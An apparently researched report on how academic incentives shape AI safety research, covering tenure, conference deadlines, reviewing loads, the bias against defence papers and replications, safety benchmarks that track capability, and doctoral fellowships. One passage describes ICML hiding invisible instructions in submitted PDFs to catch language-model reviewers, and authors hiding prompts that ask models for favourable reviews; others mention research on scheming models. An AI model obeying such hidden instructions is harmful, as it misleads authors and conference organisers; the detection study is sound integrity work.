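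The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on output. Novelty rose without a sharp break at tenure, so some of the change may come with age and experience. Unusual combinations of references are also only a rough sign of risk. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, said that tenure appears to mark an inflection point in how scientists contribute. In the paper, he and his colleagues more cautiously say that they have shown a correlation, not a causal effect.

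Output changed smoothly, with no break like the one around American tenure, among people who graduated from similar American doctoral programmes in the same years but moved to Europe or joined US government organisations such as the national laboratories. This comparison makes it more likely that the tenure system affects output, although people who enter the tenure track may still differ from those who don't.

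Individual careers also vary widely around the average. An earlier University of Colorado Boulder study, reported by Newswise, found that only about a fifth of researchers followed the traditionally expected path of an early peak and then a long decline.

None of this research separates safety professors from their colleagues, and published accounts of their own tenure cases seem to be rare. The closest accounts come from people who apply AI to social problems such as health or poverty. In interviews for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one researcher said that computer science academia had become focused on publishing a very large number of papers. Another had no suitable venue for fieldwork early in their career, so they wrote a conventional methods paper and included the fieldwork as an application. A safety researcher could similarly present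 a study of oversight as a new training method, but would then have to spend much of her time on the method.

### Whether critics overstate the pressure

Some people who know universities well think critics exaggerate these problems. In their view, professors rise to the top mainly because their research is good, and they learn to spend little time on everything else. They also think a talented person can usually find a question that is both important and publishable. Tripodi and colleagues' results partly support this view, because professors were more likely to produce their most cited paper before tenure than after it. The tenure deadline does not prevent influential work and may encourage it.

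The main conferences accept far more safety papers than they did a few years ago, so hiring and tenure committees can judge a specialist in interpretability or red-teaming much as they would any other machine-learning researcher. Publishing is also useful in itself because it makes researchers explain their methods to people who do not already agree with them.

This argument is strongest for subjects that reviewers already like. Papers on control are so rare at those conferences that a professor who wanted to build a career on it would have had few examples to show a committee. Companies have also neglected control, so tenure pressure is not the only possible reason these papers are rare.

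Russell and Bengio had secure careers long before they became prominent in AI safety, so their examples are evidence of what tenured professors can do but don't settle how tenure pressure affects junior faculty. Better evidence would come from assistant professors whose safety work met with indifference, whether or not they got tenure, but nobody seems to have collected such cases. Without them, the most defensible view is that tenure pressure has little effect on safety topics that conferences already accept and a much larger effect on slow, confidential or unfashionable work.

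### Changing what committees count

Computer scientists have changed tenure criteria before. In 1999 the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* argued against relying on journal articles alone, and departments such as Swarthmore's now treat conferences as the main publication venue.

The CRA has since tried to stop committees from counting papers. Friedman and Schneider (2015), in *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, proposed that universities judge job candidates on their best one or two publications and tenure candidates on their most important three to five, which could include software. They also wanted interim reviews to recognise that good research may take two or three years to produce a publication, and to accept evidence of progress such as a working prototype.

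In the example, the main obstacle to the long project is that only 10 per cent of people who fail at it get tenure. If committees gave tenure to half of them, on the strength of good methods and useful partial results, her overall chance would rise from 30 to 60 per cent. She would then choose the long project if she valued tenure at less than 65 units, up from 26. To tell a well-run failure from a badly run one, committees would again need letter writers who understand the subject.

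Friedman and Schneider warned that if only a few papers counted, professors might collaborate less on projects they did not lead, and some might avoid exploratory work. They also predicted that pressure for higher numbers would soon return. Ten years later, Amato and colleagues reported that the volume of publications had grown despite the field's emphasis on quality. They thought counting papers might be contributing to plagiarism, groups of reviewers who help get one another's papers accepted, and submissions written largely by AI.

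Credit for evaluations and software may be easier to introduce, because a single department can do it. Amato and colleagues recommend that departments document how they will fairly judge interdisciplinary candidates whose fields have different norms. A department hiring a safety researcher could agree in writing that a published evaluation of a leading company's model counts as a major contribution, and send the test code to the letter writers. The department would still have to persuade the university committee, and the agreement would help the researcher little if she moved elsewhere.

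Joint posts and leave would let professors work inside companies or government institutes, where they could use models and data that universities lack. A company salary could also narrow the pay gap with industry. Amato and colleagues support both arrangements, but they warn that split appointments leave less time for the work that earns promotion and ask committees to adjust their expectations. Without that adjustment, an assistant professor who spent a year testing models at the UK AI Security Institute could return with confidential reports, few papers and one year less before her tenure decision.

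CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, counts only professors with at least a 75 per cent appointment for the whole academic year. A department that let a safety researcher split her time equally between the university and an outside institute would therefore lose all her papers from its score.

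## Conference deadlines, novelty and benchmark scores

Most papers in a computer scientist's tenure file are conference papers, and each of the big machine-learning conferences takes submissions once a year. The doctoral student described earlier, who wanted to know whether a language model's safety training survives retraining, would plan his experiments around one of those deadlines.

### One paper through the cycle

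The submission deadline for ICML 2026 was 28 January, and reviews were due by 12 March. Authors could reply to the reviewers from 24 March to 7 April, in messages of at most 5,000 characters. Decisions were due on 30 April, and the conference met in Seoul in July.

If he started work in September, he had under five months, and writing would take up the last few weeks. He would have to cut something, perhaps by testing one family of models instead of four, or trying three ways of retraining them instead of ten. If he was also proposing a safeguard, he might leave out the hardest test, in which an attacker knows how the safeguard works and adapts to it. A reviewer may notice the gap, but if nobody does, the paper counts the same on his CV. Some studies, such as following a safeguard through a year of use, don't fit the timetable unless the lab can publish them in parts.

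Roughly three in four submissions are rejected. A researcher who ran experiments in the autumn of 2025 and had his paper rejected by ICML on 30 April 2026 could have tried NeurIPS, where reviewing began on 29 May and decisions were due on 24 September (NeurIPS, 2026). He would have had less than a month to revise, which is enough to answer the reviewers' simpler complaints but rarely enough to run new experiments. Accepted papers will be presented in December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). If NeurIPS also rejected his paper, he could return to ICML, whose next deadline is 22 January 2027 (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*). That conference opens in Rio de Janeiro on 31 July 2027, almost two years after he ran the experiments.

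Other conferences let authors resubmit sooner, sometimes within days. A post on an authors' forum, *ICLR 2026*, pointed out that ICLR's reviews would come out on 11 November, two days before the deadline for CVPR, a computer vision conference. It predicted that a large number of papers would move from one to the other. Two days is enough time to reformat a paper but not to fix the problems the reviewers raised.

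While a paper awaits publication, companies release new models, and a reviewer may reasonably ask whether the result still holds. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. An explanation of why retraining weakens a model's safety training may apply to its successors, while a list of prompts that fool one model probably won't. The delay therefore gives students a reason to choose deeper questions, even though conference deadlines favor ones they can answer quickly.

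### Twice as many papers in a year

The number of submissions has grown very fast. The 2025 figures for ICML come from the organisers' email to authors, as quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* The other figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and an ICML fact sheet.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
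|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

ICML's submissions doubled from 2025 to 2026, after rising by 28 per cent the year before. The 2025 total leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review, and the 2026 total may include them, but this probably explains only a small part of the increase. ICML accepted almost the same share of papers in both years, but there were twice as many to review in 2026.

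Overworked reviewers give less reliable scores. ICML warned that noisy scores encourage authors to submit borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. If a mediocre paper has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance at each attempt, it has a 58 per cent chance of being accepted within three attempts and an 82 per cent chance within six. If all papers had those odds and were resubmitted until accepted, each would be reviewed four times on average, and three-quarters of the submissions at any conference would be repeats. In practice, authors improve their papers or give up, so the true share is lower, but every repeat still needs new reviewers.

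AI tools have made the problem worse. The organisers of ICLR write that much of the growth came before AI could do significant research, but that modern systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them. They add that current systems are poor at choosing research questions, even when the claims are correct. They cite the chairs of another conference, COLM, who complained of "slopterpretability". Interpretability is the largest subject in safety research, so safety reviewers probably see a good deal of it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR said it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, because careless use often leads to false claims and invented references.

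ICLR reported that about 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. They write that many of the papers without an author on the committee were clearly poor or AI-generated, but many others were excellent.

For 2027, ICLR will limit each author to 20 submissions, and new authors to one if they have no qualified reviewer among their co-authors. The second limit will hardly affect doctoral students who write with established professors, but policy scholars, and safety non-profit researchers who have published only on forums, will get a single attempt if they lack such a co-author. ICLR acknowledges that established interdisciplinary researchers may lose out and that some qualified reviewers may offer their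 names to papers they did not work on.

Reviewers use AI too, and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tried to catch those who broke its rules. One policy banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use models to understand papers and polish their reports. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, invisible to a person but readable by a language model, asking the model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Authors had already tried hiding instructions that ask a model for a favourable review, which ICML forbids.

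They found 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each one. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the author reviewing on each paper's behalf had broken the rule. The true number of violations must be higher, because a reviewer could avoid detection by rewording the text or removing the instruction, and the method became public early in the review period. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they did not judge the quality of the reviews. A reviewer who copies a chatbot's report may still have read the paper, but its authors cannot tell.

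### The preference for new results

ICLR's organisers say that reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether its finding is new, unexpected and important. They describe correctness as mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective. A reviewer with several papers to read in a month can form a view of a paper's novelty from its introduction, while checking its correctness may mean rerunning the code. Hurried reviewers therefore very likely lean on novelty.

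A replication, in which researchers repeat someone else's experiment, does badly when reviewers look for novelty. If the original result holds up, the researchers have found nothing new. If it doesn't, they must convince reviewers that the mistake was in the original study, which takes more work than reporting a new result.

Null results are also hard to publish, and in safety research this can distort what people believe about AI systems. Suppose a model does not try to deceive its users, and twenty labs check for deception with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. On average, one lab will find deception. Its paper is surprising and has a good chance of publication, while the other nineteen labs have little to submit. A paper described in Transformer warns that research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the errors of scientists who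 studied language in apes 50 years ago. It notes that most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, close-knit community that has argued that superintelligent AI could arrive soon. It also warns that researchers who are concerned about AI may read too much into what models do. If conferences prefer surprising findings, they will publish fewer papers that would correct such a misreading.

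Conferences also give little reward for maintaining an existing evaluation. A benchmark goes out of date when models start to score near the maximum, when its questions leak into training data, or when a company withdraws the model used for the original scores. Someone then has to write new questions and rerun the tests, but a paper on the third version is much harder to present as new than a paper on the first. Universities can do this work. Munger points out that academics have kept datasets such as the American National Elections Survey going for decades, usually with university or government money, and that almost no company has an incentive to do the same. But he thinks pressure to publish ever more papers threatens such projects.

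### Why attacks are easier to publish than defences

The preference for new results also affects the balance between attack and defence research. An attack paper shows how to make an AI system fail, for example by fooling it or extracting its training data. A defence paper offers a way to prevent or detect such failures. Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attack papers too much.

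Zhang, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, began with 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, long reviews that organise existing security research on a topic. He classified the papers they cite as attacks or defences by their main contribution, leaving out surveys, benchmarks and papers with no clear emphasis. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper.

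That ratio depends heavily on which reviews he chose. One, on a type of attack against image classifiers and similar systems, cites 172 attacks and five defences. Another, on methods that come with a mathematical guarantee, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attacks per defence. Excluding the first review lowers the ratio to 1.1, and excluding the second instead raises it to 1.9. Attacks outnumber defences in all three cases and in at least 11 of the 16 reviews, so the direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size.

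Zhang then counted the papers in 21 more surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence for the 15 where he could calculate a ratio. Averaging ratios exaggerates the gap, because a survey with five attacks per defence raises the average far more than one with five defences per attack lowers it. The surveys cite an average of about 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Some of his labels are also debatable. For example, he counts tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks, though many of their users would call them defences.

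The balance between attacks and defences varies by conference. Among the papers cited in the 16 reviews, those from security conferences and journals include 2.1 attacks for each defence, and all four major security conferences have more attacks than defences. The imbalance is larger at computer vision conferences. But NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, the general conferences where most safety papers appear, each have slightly more defences than attacks. Zhang concludes that the balance depends on the habits of each research community as well as on the subject.

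In AI safety, whether papers on attacks outnumber papers on defences depends on what counts as a defence. In Silva and Oduro's count, papers on red-teaming outnumber those on safeguards by more than three to one. If papers on resisting hostile inputs and on alignment training also count as defences, defence papers outnumber red-teaming papers by about three to two. Zhang says his sources may not fully cover safety and alignment.

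His explanation for the imbalance still applies to much safety work, because attack and defence papers have to prove different things. Researchers can demonstrate an attack with one case in which a system fails, but to demonstrate a defence they have to show that it works across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful. An attack can also rely on favourable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct private data from the updates a model sends during training are often strongest when each update is based on a single example, which is rare in practice.

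Each new model gives attackers a new target, so applying a known technique to the latest chatbot may be enough for a paper. Defences interfere with one another. For example, a method that makes a model harder to fool may make it leak more private data, so a careful author has to test for that. A defence paper loses much of its value if someone later breaks the defence, whereas an attack paper can still teach readers something after developers have fixed the flaw.

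Defences can also be expensive. Researchers have extracted neural networks by using fairly accessible laboratory equipment to measure the physical signals a chip gives off, and stopping this may require a company to redesign its hardware. Zhang suspects that some companies have working defences but keep them private, in which case the public record makes the field look weaker than it is.

Zhang considers the objection that researchers should map how AI systems fail before trying to protect them, since a premature defence can give false confidence. He accepts this for new subjects but not for older ones, such as attacks on image classifiers, where researchers have been finding weaknesses for years. He adds that the gap widened as the field grew, from about 2016 to 2021, although a focus on discovery should have faded by then. The fall after 2022 probably reflects only the delay before reviews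 cite recent papers.

The other objection is that the field has enough published defences and needs engineers to put them into products. Zhang partly agrees, and would broaden his demand to include deployment, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned. He thinks public defence research still matters because private engineering does not build shared knowledge. He proposes no specific reform of reviewing or funding, and leaves the design of better incentives to future work.

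His argument also helps explain why some published safeguards have disappointed. Researchers who re-tested them with stronger or more persistent attacks have repeatedly overturned the original claims. The original authors had often tested only against existing attacks, not ones designed to get round the new method. Such adaptive testing takes time and skill, and authors who do it thoroughly shortly before a deadline may end up with no paper, although everyone else would benefit from the testing.

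### Benchmark scores and general ability

Benchmarks make reviewing easier, because a new method either beats the previous score or doesn't. They also encourage benchmark chasing, in which researchers choose and adjust methods to raise the score rather than to solve the problem the benchmark represents.

A lab can overstate its results without any dishonesty. Suppose it tests safeguards on 300 dangerous requests and has twenty versions of its method, each of which would refuse 80 per cent of such requests on average. With only 300 requests, each version's score will typically differ from 80 per cent by about 2.3 percentage points by chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 84 per cent. The lab reports that version and appears to have gained four points. In practice the versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the apparent gain would be smaller.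 The lab would need a new set of requests to check how much of it was luck, and few labs write one in the week before a deadline.

A safety benchmark can also mislead by measuring general ability under another name. Ren and colleagues tested for this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They compared the scores of many language models on safety benchmarks with a measure of the models' general capability, and found that many of the benchmarks tracked it closely. A developer could therefore train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and describe the result as progress in safety. (Transformer uses "safety-washing" for something else, the way company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic while presenting themselves as the people to build it responsibly.)

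If a hypothetical safety benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with general capability across 30 models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, differences in capability would account for about 81 per cent of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared). Ranking the models by safety score would then mostly repeat their ranking by capability.

Suppose that models with 10 more points of capability typically score 8 points higher on safety. A company releases a model with 20 more points of capability than its last one, and its safety score rises by 17. The extra capability alone would typically add 16 points, so the company's safety work accounts for only about one. A university lab then retrains an existing model and raises its safety score by 6 without changing its capability. The lab's smaller improvement is much better evidence that a safety technique works.

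A safety benchmark can be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that makes fewer factual errors is safer for a patient who asks it about medicines, even if the improvement comes only from greater capability. But developers will probably raise such scores anyway, so a grant is better spent on problems that greater capability does not solve. NSF applied a similar rule when it refused to fund projects that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate. The correlation also describes only past models, and might not hold under a new training method. Some dangers grow with capability, so safety scores on a benchmark of weapons-making knowledge would get worse as models became more capable.

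Researchers could deal with much of this by reporting capability and safety scores together, before and after applying their method. This would add little work or expense, since the general benchmarks are freely available and most labs run them anyway.

### The case for deadlines, benchmarks and review

Many researchers would defend the system despite these faults. Deadlines make labs stop adding experiments and write down what they have found, and students get comments from strangers at least once a year. Benchmarks help small labs because a student at an unknown university can show on a public test that his method beats a well-known company's. Without a common test, reviewers would probably rely more on reputation.

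ICLR's organisers say peer review helps readers see which of many thousands of papers deserve attention and gives authors a reason to make their work more thorough before anyone sees it. They say it also gives policymakers and journalists who can't judge the technical details some sign that an expert has checked them, and gives universities and funders an early indication of quality. ICLR's process is unusually open, since authors can revise papers during the review and the organisers publish even rejected papers with the authors' names.

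Blog posts have some of these advantages. Transformer reports that LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, host detailed, good-faith discussions far faster than any conference. But the people who reply often belong to the same small community as the author. Language-processing researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream conferences. A reviewer from language processing would have a good chance of noticing the duplication. The case for peer review is therefore strongest when a competent reviewer reads the work, and the growth in submissions makes that less likely each year.

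### Remedies

Conference organisers have started to treat reviewing as an obligation for authors. According to ICML, its 2026 conference required authors to nominate a qualified co-author of each paper as a reviewer, and anyone who submitted four or more papers had to help run the review process. ICML also asked authors with several papers to rank their own submissions, so that organisers could look again at reviews that disagreed with the ranking. These measures bring in more reviewers and may catch careless reviews, but they don't change what reviewers prefer.

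Rolling review addresses the deadline more directly. The main language-processing conferences share a system called ACL Rolling Review, in which authors submit in one of several cycles a year and can then take the finished reviews to a conference. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper with its earlier reviews instead of starting again with new reviewers. The system still depends on volunteer reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) threatened to automatically reject any paper whose authors had not registered to review, and to stop late reviewers from seeing the reviews of their own work. Authors also still aim for the cycle that feeds the conference they want, so they still face deadlines, though they have more to choose from.

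Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, inviting researchers to try to repeat published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that, after eight editions, the challenge becomes an official track of the conference for the first time in 2026. NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for the track, compared with 5,290 in the main track a year earlier. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment, and researchers will present their papers only in Sydney. Sixteen papers can't check much of the literature, but a student can now list a replication as a NeurIPS paper, which should make the work easier to justify to a supervisor.

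Negative results have gained a smaller place at conferences. In 2026, NeurIPS required main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results" (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers are not supposed to reject a paper of this type merely because its method failed, though they may still find the failure uninteresting. Another type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for very original ideas that no single paper could fully test, and might suit early work on controlling a model that resists its developers. NeurIPS expects most authors to choose "General".

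Position-paper tracks accept arguments, including ones like Zhang's about how the field works. Academics can use them to publish peer-reviewed criticism that might otherwise appear only on a blog. The tracks are small, and the NeurIPS pilot in 2025 accepted about 40 of roughly 500 eligible submissions. Chatbots can also write arguments much more easily than they can run experiments, and NeurIPS (2026) now requires position papers to be substantially human-written, with AI limited to tasks such as copy-editing.

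Journals without fixed deadlines may help slow research the most. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* review papers as they arrive, and NeurIPS (2026) will include presentations of 88 journal papers in December, 64 of them from TMLR. The TMLR papers include two defences, a detector for malicious prompts and a method for finding poisoned examples in training data. Another is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models and first appeared as a preprint in 2023. A conference slot helps with hiring and tenure committees that know NeurIPS better than a young journal. A lab that submits to TMLR can spend another two months attacking its own safeguard before submitting, provided its student does not need the publication sooner.

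## Doctoral training and PhD fellowships

Doctoral students run most of the experiments in university safety research, and a few of them become the professors who train the next students. To work on safety, a student needs a university place, money to live on and a professor willing to supervise the work. Different people control each of these, and any of them can steer the student towards safety research or away from it.

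### From application to thesis

In the United States, students usually apply around December to start the following autumn, and they name the professors they hope to work with. A committee may turn down an applicant whose record it likes because no professor wants a student on her topic. If she is unsure whether a department will welcome AI safety research, she can describe her interest as robust machine learning or interpretability, which most departments recognise, and raise her wider interest in AI safety once she arrives.

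Some programmes admit students before matching them with supervisors. One is SAINTS, a government-funded doctoral centre for AI safety at the University of York. According to the university's *SAINTS CDT*, applicants do not have to find a supervisor or write a research proposal. The university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* says that academics read the first-stage forms without the applicants' names, then invite the best candidates to a day of group discussions and interviews. Students and their supervisors settle the project after the offer, partly according to which datasets and case studies they can get. This helps people with no contacts in the field, but students have to accept a place before they know exactly what they will study.

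A PhD student's funding can come from a professor's grant, a teaching post or a fellowship. A student on a grant works on whatever the professor promised the funder. A teaching post leaves the student freer to choose a topic but takes up to 20 hours a week in many American departments. With a fellowship, an outside body pays, so a professor who is curious about AI safety but has no grant for it can take on a student at little cost. The funder decides who gets a fellowship and sometimes which topics qualify.

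American PhD students spend much of their first year or two on courses, then take a qualifying exam and present a thesis proposal to a committee. By that point a student has probably written a paper or two with her adviser, and the easiest proposal extends them. The adviser therefore has the most influence in the first year, when the student knows least about what else she could do. Later, conference reviewers decide which of her papers count. If she needs three papers to graduate, spending two years studying how to contain a model that works against its developers will seem too risky, much as it does to an assistant professor.

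The thesis rarely changes a student's direction. York asks for 80,000 words, while many computing departments accept several published papers with an introduction and a conclusion. Examiners can demand corrections, but the research is finished by then.

### Fellowships and their conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 grants programme, has funded doctoral students since 2021 through fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, a living allowance of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. The allowance was also $40,000 at the launch, according to *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), published by CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre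 at Berkeley, so inflation has since reduced its value.

The institute has named 17 fellows in five yearly classes, eight of them in the first. Six of the 17 are at Berkeley. The institute funds only research on "AI existential safety", meaning work that could help prevent human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars does not qualify on its own, and interpretability research counts only as far as it helps people work out whether a system could cause a catastrophe in new circumstances. Much of what the big conferences accept as safety research would need some extra justification to qualify.

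Fellows also promise to give half their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to charity if they join Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or a similar company within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. The Future of Life Institute considers taking such a job a net negative for humanity when the company is racing to build very powerful AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation.

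The promise is expensive, but it may not be a complete deterrent. Transformer reports that the average computer science stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. At that ratio, a $40,000 stipend corresponds to a $200,000 salary, and a fellow who gave half away would keep $100,000 before tax. The promise may have a greater effect earlier, by discouraging students who hope to work at a company from applying. Researchers disagree about whether company safety teams reduce risk or mainly help their employers go faster, so it is unclear whether this effect is good for safety.

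The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems cooperate, or come into conflict, with one another and with people. It chose 14 fellows from 240 applications for 2026, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Applicants in the top 1 per cent (two or three people) could also get up to $40,000 a year for living costs for up to three years. The foundation also steers fellows' topics by preferring work that could have a positive effect at a very large scale over narrower applications, such as coordination between autonomous vehicles. Fellows can extend their year only if their research stays on cooperative AI and the foundation has the money.

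OpenAI ran a more generous scheme in 2023. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a one-year fellowship of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The fellowships were part of a $10 million programme, run with Eric Schmidt, on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It asked recipients for a short email each quarter and public results at the end.

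These terms interfered little with the research, but a one-year award covers only a fifth of a five-year doctorate. The scheme also depended on one team's standing inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) cites an investigation in *The New Yorker* that reported OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team. To continue, a student who had changed subject for the money would have needed another funder or an adviser willing to pay for the new topic.

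Mace AI's fellowship at the University of Virginia has a similar weakness, because the company has promised only one year of funding. Greg Frank, the company's chief scientist, says it did not keep the work in-house because he wants outsiders to be able to inspect and verify methods for assessing safety (Mace AI, 2026). He is also interested in how to measure harm that several agents cause together, which might not be found by checking each agent separately. This is a good research question, but a student whose funding is up for renewal each year will know that it is close to what Mace AI sells.

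Other sponsors settle more before the doctorate begins. The Bosch Research Foundation is funding a doctorate at York on assuring AI in safety-critical uses, subject to its approval of the chosen candidate, according to the University of York's *Model-based assurance of AI for safety-critical applications*. The defence company Qinetiq tops up the stipend for a York project on drones, a subject already named in the title of the university's advertisement, *Safety of AI for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

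Google's general fellowships are much larger than any of these safety schemes. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million for 148 students, an average of about $88,000 each. The awards are not specific to safety, so safety students compete with applicants from the other fields Google funds.

### Doctoral centres in Britain

Britain funds doctoral students in groups as well as individually. In October 2023 UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, announced £117 million for 12 centres for doctoral training in AI, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023). Most of the money has little to do with safety, because it goes to centres covering subjects such as healthcare, agriculture and the media.

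York's centre plans to take 60 students over five years, about 12 in each intake. The first group started in September 2024. Full-time students get four years of funding, which covers their fees and a tax-free stipend. The course page lists the stipend as £20,780, the standard national rate for 2025–26. Students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork. More than thirty companies, regulators, charities and government bodies are involved, and some offer placements, supply data or expect to hire graduates.

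The centre defines safety broadly. Its reading list begins with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but also covers sepsis treatment, legal liability for accidents and the assurance of autonomous systems. Students can come from law, philosophy, sociology or health sciences, and can take a programming course beforehand if they need one. A project on whether chatbots deceive their overseers could probably fit the centre's human oversight theme, but a student's partners are more likely to bring her problems about vehicles or hospitals.

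The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, an older centre run by King's College London with Imperial College London, concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and logic. Its *PhD programme* argues that researchers can verify symbolic models and guarantee the safety of solutions based on them. Today's leading chatbots are neural networks with no such explicit rules, so the guarantees do not carry over directly. About 12 students were due to join in September 2022, according to Meroño Peñuela. In 2025 the centre's *Apply Now* advertised a studentship tied to an existing project on auditing AI assistants that help to write articles.

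### Places for 2026 and 2027

Students who hope to start in 2027 have fewer dedicated options than students a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered its programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation will not cover tuition or living costs for its next fellows, according to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Imperial College London's *Join us for a PhD* advertises places in a lab whose staff include specialists in evaluating language models, though the lab does not work only on safety.

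| Programme | Support | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin fellowships | Fees and $40,000 a year for five years | Paused, with no date for reopening |
| SAINTS, York | Fees and stipend for four years | 2027–28 competition due to open in November or December |
| Cooperative AI | $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity | Open until 20 December 2026 |
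| Imperial lab | Funding for about a dozen students, including some from overseas | Rolling applications, most to enrol by October 2027 |
| Mace AI, Virginia | One student for 2026–27 | Under way, renewable |

None of the open competitions in the table would cover the full cost of a doctorate in AI safety at an American university. Most students there will need funding from a professor's grant, a teaching post or a general fellowship.

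### Supervisors

There seems to be no published count of professors who take students on safety topics. Indirect evidence suggests that students outnumber them. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing researchers into interpretability. Professors can therefore respond to demand, at least when the new subject is close to their old one.

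The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for 14 places, which shows a shortage of fellowships. It is weaker evidence of a shortage of supervisors, because many applicants may already have had one.

Supervisors are also hard to replace when they leave for companies. Suppose a professor admits one student each autumn, each doctorate takes five years, and she leaves after six years. Two of her six students will have finished, and four will be partway through. Some of those four might have followed her to another university. If she goes to a company, they can find a new adviser in the department, ask her to keep supervising part-time if her employer allows it, or leave, perhaps with a master's degree.

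When an adviser leaves, the students funded by her grants are in the worst position, because the university has to find another principal investigator or give up the unspent money. Students with their own fellowships can at least join a new adviser without needing his funding. But he may not know their subject, and the easiest way for them to finish is often to move their research towards his.

An adviser without safety expertise can be enough for some topics. The Cooperative AI fellows include students of professors of machine learning, cognitive science and information studies. Dhara Yu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, studies how people and AI systems develop social norms, and her adviser, Bill Thompson, is in the same field. An expert in cryptography or statistics can teach students to design sound experiments and notice when they have fooled themselves.

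Such an adviser is less able to tell her whether the experiment matters for safety. He may not know that someone has already tried the idea and abandoned it, or that the problem disappears when models get better. She would need a second supervisor or an outside mentor for advice on this. York's centre gives each student more than one supervisor and places her among others working on related problems, which probably protects students better than relying on one professor. No study seems to have compared how safety students fare under expert and non-expert advisers.

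### Where graduates go

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which used the Computing Research Association's survey of North American departments, found that about 71 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2022, the latest year it covered, and 20 per cent went to academia. In 2011, industry and academia each took about 41 per cent. These figures are several years old, cover all of AI and don't show how many of those in industry work on safety.

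If York's 60 students followed the same pattern, about 12 would stay in universities, and not all of those would get permanent posts. Training more doctoral students therefore adds supervisors slowly. The Future of Life Institute lists a professorship for only one Buterin fellow, Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Most of the others began in 2023 or later or may still be studying, so it is early to judge. Jin's lab has already published studies of how retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards and how models fail to cooperate, so one fellowship may produce several more safety researchers.

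### A doctorate that starts in 2026

A student who began a doctorate in September 2026 will finish in 2031 if it takes five years, or 2032 if it takes six. If NeurIPS rejected her first serious paper in September 2027, she could submit it to ICML in January 2028 and would probably hear the result that spring.

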